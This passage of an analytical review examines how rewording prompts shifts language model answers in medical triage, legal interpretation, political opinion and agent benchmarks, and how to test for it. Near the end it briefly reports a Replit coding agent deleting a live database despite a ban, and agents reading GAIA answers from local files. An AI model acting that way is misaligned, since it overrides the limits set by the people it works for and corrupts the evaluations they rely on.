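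$$A_{\text{voters}}=1-p(1-p),\qquad A_{\text{new}}=1-p(1-p)-4p^2(1-p)^2$$

where the first figure is for the three who voted and the second is for a new physician who reads the same text. If $p$ is 0.86, the two figures are 88% and 82%. We would therefore expect a drop of about 6 points even if nobody had changed a word. The physicians' actual drop was smaller, so there is no sign that the rewrites affected their judgement. The models had no vote, so this cannot explain their losses.

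However, the models' losses are oddly uniform. Qwen lost between 12 and 15 points whichever edit GPT-4o made, although changing "28F" to "28M" has little in common with adding "really". GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in Brittlebench. GPT-4o may have changed more than instructed, or the runs on the originals may have differed in some other way. Asking GPT-4o to copy the posts without changing anything, then testing the models on the copies, would help rule out these explanations.

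Gourabathina and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same answer to both versions. This excluded 9 to 27% of the cases, depending on the edit and the question. On average over all four edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.5, Qwen 13.0 and MedGemma 1.3. (The published average for DeepSeek is 14.2, but the figures for its three questions average 10.9.) The physicians gained 0.8 points, which means little because the researchers had selected cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

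MedGemma's small loss does not make it a good choice. On the originals from all four sources, its accuracy on each question was between 70% and 78%, while always giving the more common answer would have been correct about 85% of the time.

### Hesitant patients

In one published case, a cancer patient has had pain and trouble swallowing for a week and asks whether the treatment is to blame. In the hesitant version, which differs by two words, the patient has "some" difficulty swallowing and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. A majority of the physicians recommended a visit and a test or other resource for both versions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Qwen recommended a visit and a test or other resource for the original, but neither for the hesitant version. Painful swallowing during cancer treatment can be a sign of an infection, so a patient who followed the models' answer to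 the hesitant version could miss care that the physicians thought necessary.

Hesitation had the opposite effect in another case. A patient with stomach pain suspects a spicy lunch, which is "probably why" in the original and "could be contributing" in the hesitant version. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version, but all five models recommended tests only in the hesitant one.

Both changes make some sense if the models took the added words at face value. In the first case, the hedges made the symptom sound milder and the side effect more probable. In the second, they weakened a harmless explanation. A doctor could object that a good listener should respond to such wording, because tone can be clinical evidence. A frightened patient may be describing something worse than the words alone suggest, and a vague account can itself be a sign of confusion.

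The physicians heard the same tone and still gave the same advice, which partly answers this objection. But a yes-or-no verdict can miss a change in confidence, because a physician who is 95% sure that a patient should come in and one who is 60% sure both answer yes. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged verdict does not prove two versions clinically equivalent. The objection is much weaker for the patient who had trouble swallowing, because doubt about how bad a symptom is would normally be a reason to examine the patient, and the models stopped recommending an examination.

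The objection does show a limit of artificial rewrites. GPT-4o added the hedges without knowing what the patient was unsure of, so they carry no information, though a real patient's "maybe" sometimes does. A better test would include patients who hedge out of habit and patients who are truly unsure, and check whether the model treats them differently. It would also let the model ask the patient questions, as a doctor would.

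### Other medical tests

*The Medium is the Message* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that edits of this kind tended to make models recommend less care. But in the 2026 benchmark, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often increased the difference. Whether models err toward too little or too much care therefore seems to depend on the model and the cases.

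The group also compared people with models in 2025. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 clinical texts to four models and to 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. The students recommended managing at home far more often than the models did. To measure stability, the researchers calculated the mutual information between the answers to the original and to the rewritten version, which shows how much one answer reveals about the other:

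$$\text{MI}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the yes-or-no answers to the two versions. Mutual information was higher for the students, and the paper concludes that models are more sensitive to gender and style than the students are.

The measure does not support that conclusion well, because it is always low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. For example, a model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes its answer would have a mutual information of 0.10. A student who says yes half the time and changes one answer in five after a rewrite would score 0.19, higher than the model despite being less consistent. This matters here because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource. The 2026 benchmark's comparison with fixed answers avoids the problem.

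MedPerturb also included a change that affected people more than models. When GPT-4 rewrote a case as a conversation between doctor and patient, or as a summary of one, the students recommended fewer resources and more care at home, while the models' recommendations hardly changed. The paper notes that such rewriting may hide or play down clinical details. If it did, the students were right to change their recommendations, and the models should have changed theirs too.

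Instructions written by a hospital's software team can vary too. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three open models on six invented emergencies, each unfolding in three stages, with the instructions worded in 21 ways. The models had to assign probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving oxygen or moving the patient to intensive care. Rewording always shifted the probabilities of the actions more than those of the diagnoses. At the last stage, with the basic set-up, the most probable action differed from the one under the neutral instruction in 39 to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model.

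Those percentages overstate the effect of harmless rewording. Some of the instructions changed how much risk the model should tolerate or how urgent the case was, so a different answer is reasonable. The comparisons also include random variation between runs. A patient with pneumonia may need both oxygen and antibiotics, so changing which one comes first doesn't necessarily change the treatment. Still, the contrast between diagnoses and actions suggests that testing only diagnoses could miss much of the instability that affects patients.

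Spelling mistakes seem to do less harm. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models handled typos, words replaced with others that sound alike, and deleted words. The tasks were recognizing emotions in tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about a patient's notes. In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. In another 104 it fell by 5 to 50%, and in 15 by more than half. Deleting words did the most damage, but it isn't harmless rephrasing because it removes information.

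Some of the improvements came from the scoring rather than from better answers. One abstract about gallbladder cancer has the official label "digestive system disease". A model called it a tumour, which is also true, but the scoring program marked this wrong. Once typos had damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the official label and gained a point.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that minor changes of wording can alter clinical advice, but its experiment provides little evidence for this. It used older models and 100 exam questions. The paper reports that "accuracy" fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, but these numbers match its figures for the response rate, which it defines as the share of valid responses, not correct ones. One of its examples also changes the meaning by replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope"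 (the instrument).

### Who bears the errors

Flips that affect users at random partly cancel out, but a person writes in much the same way from one conversation to the next. If hesitant wording makes a model less accurate, a patient who always writes hesitantly is at a disadvantage every time. This can be hard to see in an overall average. On AskDocs, GPT-4o was 8.3 points less accurate with hesitant messages, but if one patient in ten wrote that way, accuracy over all patients would fall by only 0.8 points.

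The evidence is most direct for anxious patients, because the hesitant and emphatic rewrites imitate the way they write. Gourabathina and colleagues chose these tones partly because earlier research links such language with underrepresented groups of patients and with worse care. A model that gives worse answers to messages written in these tones could therefore add to a disadvantage that some patients already have with human doctors.

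The evidence is less direct for people who are not fluent in English. They may misspell medical terms or confuse words that sound alike, and so may people who dictate their messages or type while ill. Joshi and colleagues cite research that found typos in about 14% of health searches. Their results suggest that such mistakes usually do limited harm, but their program generated the mistakes at random. People learning English make systematic mistakes with tenses, articles and word order, which could affect a description of when a symptom began.

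There is almost no evidence about dialect speakers. None of these medical studies collected messages in a dialect, and changing a few words of standard English is a poor substitute, because a dialect has its own grammar and its own names for symptoms. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in less common languages when they split words into unusual tokens. That is a reason to test dialects, but it doesn't show how models handle them.

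The evidence on gender is mixed. *The Medium is the Message* reported that models recommended different treatment for men and women. In the 2026 benchmark, most differences in accuracy between male and female patients were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate about clinic visits for women. When the researchers swapped the patients' genders, MedGemma still did worse on the cases that had originally described women, so something else about those cases is a more likely cause than the patient's stated gender.

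### Ordinary meaning in court

American judges often interpret a law or contract by its ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers of American English would understand the words. To determine it, they usually rely on their own intuition and on dictionaries, and sometimes on surveys or large collections of text. The dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* was about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", which the contractor's insurance covered. In a separate opinion in 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?"

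Newsom argued that models learn from a wide range of text, from novels to gossip magazines, and so can predict how ordinary people use words. In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", Newsom proposed a more modest role for models, alongside dictionaries and other tools.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether training on so much text is enough. They took 138 invented insurance disputes, based on real policies, and asked 15 models whether the customer was covered. Most of the models had little training beyond learning to continue text and follow instructions, because the researchers wanted to isolate what the text itself had taught them. The exception was GPT-4. Each dispute came with nine forms of the question, including:

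- Is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?
- Is John covered by the insurance—no or yes?
- Is John not covered by the insurance—yes or no?
- Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?

Across the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes, a model reached the same verdict under all nine forms only nine times. Five of those cases involved GPT-4, which was also much steadier overall, giving the same verdict under at least seven forms in 125 of the 138 disputes.

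Much of the inconsistency comes from negation. A model that says "yes" to everything would find John covered under four of the seven yes-or-no forms and not covered under the other three. Several models came close to this. Six gave the same answer to at least 92% of the disputes when asked the plainest question, and three gave it to all of them. People also find it hard to say whether they disagree that something is not so. But even when the form asked only whether the model disagreed that John was covered, the answer contradicted the model's majority verdict 61% of the time. The simplest forms are a better guide to what a judge would encounter. Answers to the plainest question contradicted the majority 9% of the time, and answers to the "no or yes" version did so 13% of the time. When the researchers left out the four most disruptive forms, the other five agreed in only a third of the combinations.

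A model could answer consistently and still misjudge how people commonly use words, so Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with a survey in which about 30 people had judged each dispute. With the plainest question and the best possible cut-off for its probabilities, GPT-4 matched the majority of people 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint damaged the house. The insurance covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people did.

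Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 in a 2026 follow-up. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the question but still matched people's judgements poorly. Better reasoning may therefore remove much of the inconsistency without making the model a reliable guide to how people speak.

### How often legal verdicts flip

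In 2025, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model reword each of five contract disputes 2,000 times. Choi found that answers varied considerably with the wording and concluded that language models are unreliable judges. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi measured how widely the probabilities varied rather than how often the verdict changed. It calculates from Choi's figures that GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 1.8% of the rewordings in one dispute, at most 3% in another and 2 to 9% in a third, but on 28 to 52% and 31 to 47% in the other two.

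These figures fit the earlier finding that answers flip mostly when a model is almost evenly split, and they should reassure anyone with a routine question about a contract. *Generative Gap Filling* also points out that all five disputes are among the most contested that reach the appeal courts, so they exaggerate how unstable a typical answer is. But judges would mainly need a chatbot when the meaning is unclear. If a verdict flips on 40% of rewordings, two judges who ask the same question in their own words will often get opposite answers without knowing it.

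*Generative Gap Filling* replies that people disagree with one another more than models do. This is a fair point against anyone who expects a single right answer, but a judge also needs to know about disagreement among people. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to settle such questions. If 55 called the trampoline work landscaping and 45 did not, the honest conclusion would be that usage is divided, which a chatbot's answer of "yes" would not show.

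Asking the chatbot a question in 100 wordings and counting the answers would measure how one model responds to 100 prompts, which is not a poll of the public. The count would estimate public usage only if the share of wordings that produce a "yes" rose and fell with the share of people who say yes, and researchers would have to check that against surveys.

People's answers also depend on wording, so a fair comparison should reword the questions for them too. The insurance survey did not do this. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) tested both people and models on reworded questions, and found that both change their answers when the labels of the answer options change. People were less affected than models by typos and by reversing the order of the labels. Sensitivity to typos is harder to excuse as a trait models share with people, also because typos have the least to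 do with meaning of these changes.

### Political opinions

Researchers have often used political questionnaires to place models on the left or right. Röttger and colleagues questioned this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), finding that models' answers to the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, changed when the statements were paraphrased, and changed again when the models could answer freely instead of choosing an option. Huang and colleagues found that changing only the grammar of policy statements can also change models' answers.

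In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education, each in its original form and in five paraphrases. The models ran at temperature 0 and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For each question, the researchers calculated the share of paraphrases that produced the most common answer. This share averaged about 90 to 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

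Many answers can change even when agreement averages 90%. With five paraphrases per question, that average means one paraphrase in ten disagrees with the rest, or one for every two questions. Half of the questions would have received more than one answer if each had at most one disagreeing paraphrase, and a quarter would have if the disagreeing paraphrases came in pairs.

A model can also reach 90% without taking much notice of the question. The researchers therefore compared the answers to the originals with those to the paraphrases using Cohen's kappa:

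$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model says "Yes" 92% of the time and "No" otherwise. Two unrelated sets of its answers would agree 85% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.32. GPT-3.5 and Llama both had a kappa of about 0.31. They agreed with each other 92.9% of the time, as we would expect if both said "Yes" to almost everything. Kappa was 0.64 for DeepSeek and Gemini and 0.67 for Claude.

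Claude agreed with each of the other models on only 33 to 48% of the prompts, although it was the most consistent by this measure. This may be because it answered "Neither" more often. A model can consistently decline to take a side, but calling that a political position would be misleading.

Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. In the published example, the original question is whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase is whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could answer no to the first paraphrase and yes to the second, perhaps because grants for poorer students would cost less than eliminating fees. Only one of the researchers checked the paraphrases, and a second reader might have rejected some. The study therefore gives an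 upper limit on how often harmless rewording changes these models' opinions.

### A flip without an answer key

When rephrasing a question changes a triage model's answer, at least one of the answers disagrees with the physicians, so researchers can count the errors. Questions about the ordinary meaning of a word have no official answers, but researchers can check a model's answers against a survey of how people understand the word. There is no comparable check for whether university should be free. A survey could not show that a model's "yes" was mistaken, because the question is about the model's position, not the public's.

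A flip on a political question is still informative, because it counts against the claim that the model has a view at all. If a model answers "yes" to one harmless wording of a question about free university and "no" to another, then "this model supports free university" is true only for one wording, and a researcher who had used the other would have published the opposite result. Similarly, a person who supports a policy in one conversation and opposes it in the next, after only a change of grammar, probably has no settled opinion on it.

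A model must answer consistently to count as having a view, but consistency is not enough. A model that answers "yes" to everything passes any test that uses only paraphrases. The test also needs reversed statements, such as "university should not be free", to which a model with a settled view would give the opposite answer. The negated questions about John's insurance are another example.

Opinion questions have no answer key, which also makes flips harder to repair. In medicine, researchers can combine a model's answers to several wordings and check whether the majority is more often right. For an opinion, the majority depends on which wordings they chose. If six wordings produce "yes" and four produce "no", adding three more that produce "no" reverses the result. Publishing the whole distribution is more accurate, for example that a model agreed with a proposal in 60% of the wordings tested,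 along with a list of those wordings.

An individual user doesn't see that distribution. Two voters who ask a chatbot about the same proposal in slightly different words may get opposite recommendations, each fluently argued, and neither voter has an answer key that would reveal the problem.

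## Newer models, agents and the case for relying on them

Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies with more accurate ones. If the new models also change their answers less when a question is reworded, some of this evidence is already out of date.

At ICML, a machine learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues presented a 2026 comparison of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All 15 worked as agents, so a misread instruction could lead to a wrong booking or refund as well as a wrong answer.

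### Agents with reworded instructions

The researchers used two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a test for general assistants, from which they took 165 questions that require web searches, file handling or short programs. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

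GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One version reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In separate runs, the instructions stayed the same but tools such as web search failed at random, or data arrived in another format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". The researchers calculated a robustness ratio for each kind of disturbance. The table summarizes the 15 agents' ratios on both benchmarks combined, using data from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

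| Disturbance | Lowest ratio | Average | Highest ratio | Agents below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased instructions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 13 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 3 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the models differ most in their sensitivity to rephrasing. They find it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but not with superficial changes of wording. In these combined results, however, the ratios for tool faults vary almost as widely, because three agents handled faults badly. The clearer difference between the two is that rephrasing hurt nearly every agent.

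The tool faults were also milder than they sound. Faults occurred in 20% of tool calls, but in the published outline of the program, the software automatically retried a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent in about 2% of its calls. A task with ten calls would have no such errors about 81% of the time. Rephrasing, by contrast, changed the instruction in every run. The comparison therefore does not show that wording is a greater threat to agents than broken tools.

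Some of the rewordings were not strictly harmless either. One version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which does part of the agent's work for it. It also asks for "recent census data", while the original asked for the most recent data available, so an older figure would be a reasonable answer. The only filter the researchers describe removed formatting residue and versions shorter than ten characters.

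Rephrasing did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request in τ-bench leads to a small set of possible actions however the customer phrases it. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search, and its later steps then build on the mistake. τ-bench agents can also ask the customer to clarify a request, which may help. Scoring may also matter, because GAIA's program compares the agent's answer with the correct text, allowing for some variation in format, while τ-bench's program checks whether the database ended up in the right state. A rewording that only changes how the agent writes its answer could therefore lower its score on GAIA but not on τ-bench.

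### Whether newer agents are steadier

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 about four months later. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 had 60.3% accuracy and a prompt robustness ratio of 0.872, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. This implies about 52.6% accuracy with rephrased instructions. GPT-5.5 had 79.5% accuracy and a ratio of 1, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

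This apparent improvement was measured on only 26 tasks, so GPT-5.2's loss of 7.7 points is equivalent to two tasks. GPT-5.5's ratio of 1 may also reflect gains and losses that cancelled out.

More reasoning made little visible difference to GPT-5.2's results. An earlier run at a very high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 67.7% and a ratio of 0.894, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

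Across all 15 agents in the Princeton tracker, more accurate agents were barely more robust to rephrased prompts. The correlation between accuracy and the prompt robustness ratio is about 0.12, although 15 agents are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The most accurate agent completed 80.0% of the tasks and had a ratio of 0.90, while the agent with the highest ratio, 0.96, completed only 50.3%.

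Rabanser and colleagues describe the latest models as modestly better at handling rephrased instructions. Their main conclusion, that two years of progress brought only small gains in reliability, is about much more than rephrasing. The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency between runs, predictability and robustness. Rephrasing is one of three parts of robustness, so it accounts for a ninth of the total. An agent could become much better at handling rephrased instructions while its overall score barely changed.

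The final results also replace those in an earlier draft. In the first runs, agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on their own computer or on websites that had copied the benchmark. The Princeton researchers then blocked access to both. An agent that has the answers doesn't need to understand the question, so the earlier runs may have hidden some sensitivity to wording.

### Easy questions, answered every time

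In November 2026, the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. It includes models released after that study. One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

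The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family of questions counted only if a model answered every variant correctly on every run, the models' scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

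These scores alone do not show how much of the drop comes from the variants. Suppose a model answers every question four times and gets 97% of the answers right. It might always fail on 16 of the 544 questions, each in a different family, and always succeed on the other three versions. Repeating a question would then make no difference, and the model would pass 88% of the families. Alternatively, its answers might vary from run to run in 19 families, with each version wrong about one time in five. The choice of version would then make no difference, and the model would pass about 86%. The pass rates are nearly the same, although the model is sensitive to the version only in the first case.

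Even the part that comes from variants reflects more than wording, because the variants can also change the objects or the layout, according to Faisal. A model that counts four mugs correctly and then miscounts five has failed on a different question. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results are less informative about typed questions.

The exam also exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because it was built from questions that a model had already failed. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd.

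On this exam, stronger models were much steadier. In the main comparison of 12 models, the strict family score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although even the weakest model could solve nearly all the families some of the time. Mikaelson and colleagues' test of choices between gambles supports the same conclusion, since rewording hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models therefore seem steadier on short, clear tasks, but the evidence of progress is weaker for agents on open-ended tasks.

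### Will greater accuracy solve the problem?

A model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that this makes separate reliability tests unnecessary, because sufficiently capable models will pass them anyway.

A short calculation supports part of this objection. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a particular question correctly when someone picks one of the wordings people might use. Two wordings picked at random then give one right and one wrong answer with a probability of $2p(1-p)$. If $a$ is the model's average accuracy over all questions and wordings, the average disagreement cannot exceed a limit:

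$$\text{disagreement}\leq 2a(1-a)$$

The limit on how often answers can flip between right and wrong is 32% at an accuracy of 80%, about 6% at 97% and 2% at 99%. A very accurate model's answers can therefore flip this way only rarely.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that current agents are far from that. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, so models will remain far from perfect on them. Two models with the same accuracy can also fail in very different ways.

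Their reply is convincing for today's agents, because even the best of them failed a fifth of the tasks. The point about harder benchmarks is weaker, because an airline's refund requests don't become harder when researchers write a new test. If the job stays the same, models may become so accurate that wording hardly matters. But companies also give better agents harder jobs, and even at 99% accuracy, a service with 10,000 requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

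The accuracy in the formula is an average over all the wordings people use, but most benchmarks use only one wording per question. A model that scores 99% on a benchmark may therefore score lower on customers' messages, so developers have to test other wordings to find out whether the objection applies.

### From sensitivity to trust

A user sees the model's answer to one wording of a question and does not know how it would have answered another. The user also cannot tell from the model's average accuracy whether this particular answer is right. Many people therefore conclude that a model sensitive to wording deserves less trust.

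If a model is right 90% of the time on questions and wordings like the user's, and the user knows nothing else, the chance of a correct answer is 90% whether the errors depend on the wording or on the question. Sensitivity to wording matters because it makes the errors harder to predict.

Suppose an airline tests two assistants on 1,000 questions, and both get 90% right. Assistant A always fails on the 100 questions about travel across time zones and always answers the rest correctly. Assistant B can answer every question but fails on one wording in ten, with no pattern that anyone has found. The airline can send questions about time zones to its staff, and A will then be right about everything else. The airline can't do the same with B, because any message might be worded in a way that makes B fail.

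Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency. They run each of $T$ tasks several times. If $s_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, the measure is equal to

$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t(1-s_t)$$

A task scores 1 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 0 if half the attempts succeed. The researchers apply the measure to repeats of the same prompt. Applied to different wordings, it would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.64, although they are equally accurate.

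Model A is the safer choice only if somebody knows its weakness. A customer who asks only about time zones will always get a wrong answer, even after asking again. When a model is steady, people can find and avoid its errors, but someone still has to look for them.

A model could make up for unpredictable errors if it detected them itself. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was. They used the AUC to measure how well this stated confidence separated successes from failures, with 0.5 being no better than chance. On the airline tasks, the AUC was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On both benchmarks combined, though, the most accurate agent reached only 0.54, so its stated confidence was almost useless for deciding which results to check.

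Uncertainty about what an agent will do also affects how people use it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users hesitated to instruct an agent because they could not tell how far it would go, a problem the researchers called "prompt gambling". The study shows a problem with trust, but it does not show that wording caused it.

### Steady but wrong

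The steadiest agent in the Princeton results failed about half of its tasks, so steadiness alone is not enough reason to rely on an agent. A model that has learned an outdated refund policy may repeat it however the question is worded. Rabanser and colleagues make the broader point that an agent can be consistent, robust and realistic about its own abilities while pursuing something other than what the user wants.

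A model can be too consistent for some uses. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people with models that simulate survey respondents. When the researchers paraphrased questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time, and the ninth, Scout, about 90%. A researcher who uses models to predict survey results would want them to vary as much as people do. Rabanser and colleagues likewise accept that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time.

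Trust requires steadiness only when errors are common or serious enough that the user has to know where to expect them. A model that fails on one wording in 100,000 would be good enough for most purposes, even if nobody could predict which one.

### What asking twice can reveal

A user can check for instability by opening a new conversation and asking the same question in other words. How much the user learns from the second answer depends on the kind of errors the model makes. The table shows the expected results for yes-or-no questions if the model is right 90% of the time. In the last row, the model always gets 5% of the questions wrong, and its other errors depend on the wording.

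| Source of errors | Both answers right | Both wrong | Answers differ | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| The wording | 81% | 1% | 18% | 99% |
| Half and half | 85% | 5% | 9% | 94% |

If the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the user should check another source, whatever caused the difference.

Agreement is harder to interpret. If all the errors depend on the wording, two matching answers are almost certainly right, but if the model has a fixed misconception, the second answer adds no information. Real models make both kinds of error, and users don't know in what proportion.

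The calculation also assumes that an unlucky first wording doesn't make an unlucky second one more likely, but the same person may use the same vague term or make the same spelling mistake twice. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, a single rewording exposed only 30% of the problems on which a model's answer was unstable. A matching second answer is therefore mild reassurance, too weak to rely on for a decision about medicine or money.

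### Agents that act without review

Users can check a model's answer by asking the question again in other words, but this method doesn't work for actions. A customer who asks an agent to book a flight, then rephrases the request, may end up with two bookings.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act on their own. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code, for example, can reject a bad suggestion.

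An example shows how much review can change the limit. Suppose that a correct change to a booking saves the airline $5 and a wrong one costs it $200. If the agent fails with probability $p$ and nobody checks its work, it is worth using only if

$$5(1-p)>200p$$

which requires a failure rate below 2.4%. Now suppose that an employee reviews every action at a cost of $2 and catches nine out of ten mistakes before they take effect. The condition becomes

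$$5(1-p)-2>20p$$

and the agent is worth using up to a failure rate of 12%. An agent that fails 10% of the time would therefore lose $15.50 per request on its own but save $0.50 with review.

An agent saves much more money when its errors are predictable. If assistant A fails only on questions about time zones and the airline sends all of those to its staff, A saves $5 on each of the other 900 requests without any review, or $4.50 on average over all 1,000. Assistant B needs an employee to check every action, so it saves only $0.50 per request. No real agent's errors are as confined as A's, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of correct actions in a row may become less careful.

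An average score is a poor guide when a single mistake can do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. They think that tests with rephrased instructions could have shown whether the agent would obey the ban. That is plausible, but they did not try it. A general benchmark would not have been enough, because the developers would have had to test this particular ban on a copy of the database.

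### Tests before release

A company that wants to deploy an agent can use its own tasks to test how sensitive the agent is to wording. The best starting point is a sample of real customer messages, with personal details removed. For each task, the company needs several messages that ask for the same thing, and someone who knows the job should confirm that they do, because even careful rewriting can lose details. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, which used a stronger kind of rewording than their main results, a customer's "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me". The total of three remained, but it was no longer clear that all three bags were checked.

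Testers should run the agent on a copy of the real system, where mistakes do no harm. As in τ-bench, they should check both what the agent did to the database and what it told the customer. They should also repeat the original wording as often as they try new wordings, to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation.

The number of tasks in a test limits how low a failure rate it can establish. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect result on 300 tasks is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A perfect result on the 26 tasks in the airline benchmark only rules out rates above about 11% with the same confidence. Five wordings of 60 tasks also make 300 runs, but they provide less evidence because versions of the same task tend to fail together.

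The company should set its limits on failures before it sees the results, with stricter limits for actions it cannot reverse. It may accept a clumsy reply in 2% of conversations but not a single refund to the wrong customer in the entire test. Counting all failures equally would hide that difference.

Checking a chatbot's answers for correctness requires an authoritative source. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of a customer who bought a full-price Air Canada ticket to attend a family funeral after the airline's chatbot wrongly said a refund would be possible later. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. If the chatbot gave the same wrong advice however the question was worded, it would have passed a test of consistency alone. Comparing its answers with the airline's policy would have exposed the mistake.

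Updating the model, the instructions or the connected software can change the results, so the company should repeat the test after each update. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers can improve a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures, for example by tuning an agent to a fixed set of test prompts. Keeping some wordings secret and regularly adding new ones from real conversations makes such tuning harder.

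## Ways to make answers steadier

Without changing the model, developers can make answers steadier by controlling the text it receives or combining its answers to several wordings of the same question. If they can train the model, they can also try to train it to give the same answer to each wording.

### Fixed templates and rewritten questions

The easiest method is a fixed template. The operator writes one instruction, tests it and inserts every user's question into it, so the operator's part of the prompt no longer varies. Xie, Liang and colleagues compared 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. Prompts were steadier when they used the field's technical terms and stated explicitly what to do. Part of the link between performance and stability is arithmetic, because a score near 100% has little room to vary.

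A template that suits one model may not suit another. Sadrieh found that two small models had the same best template for only about 30% of the datasets. A template also leaves the user's own words unchanged, including any typos.

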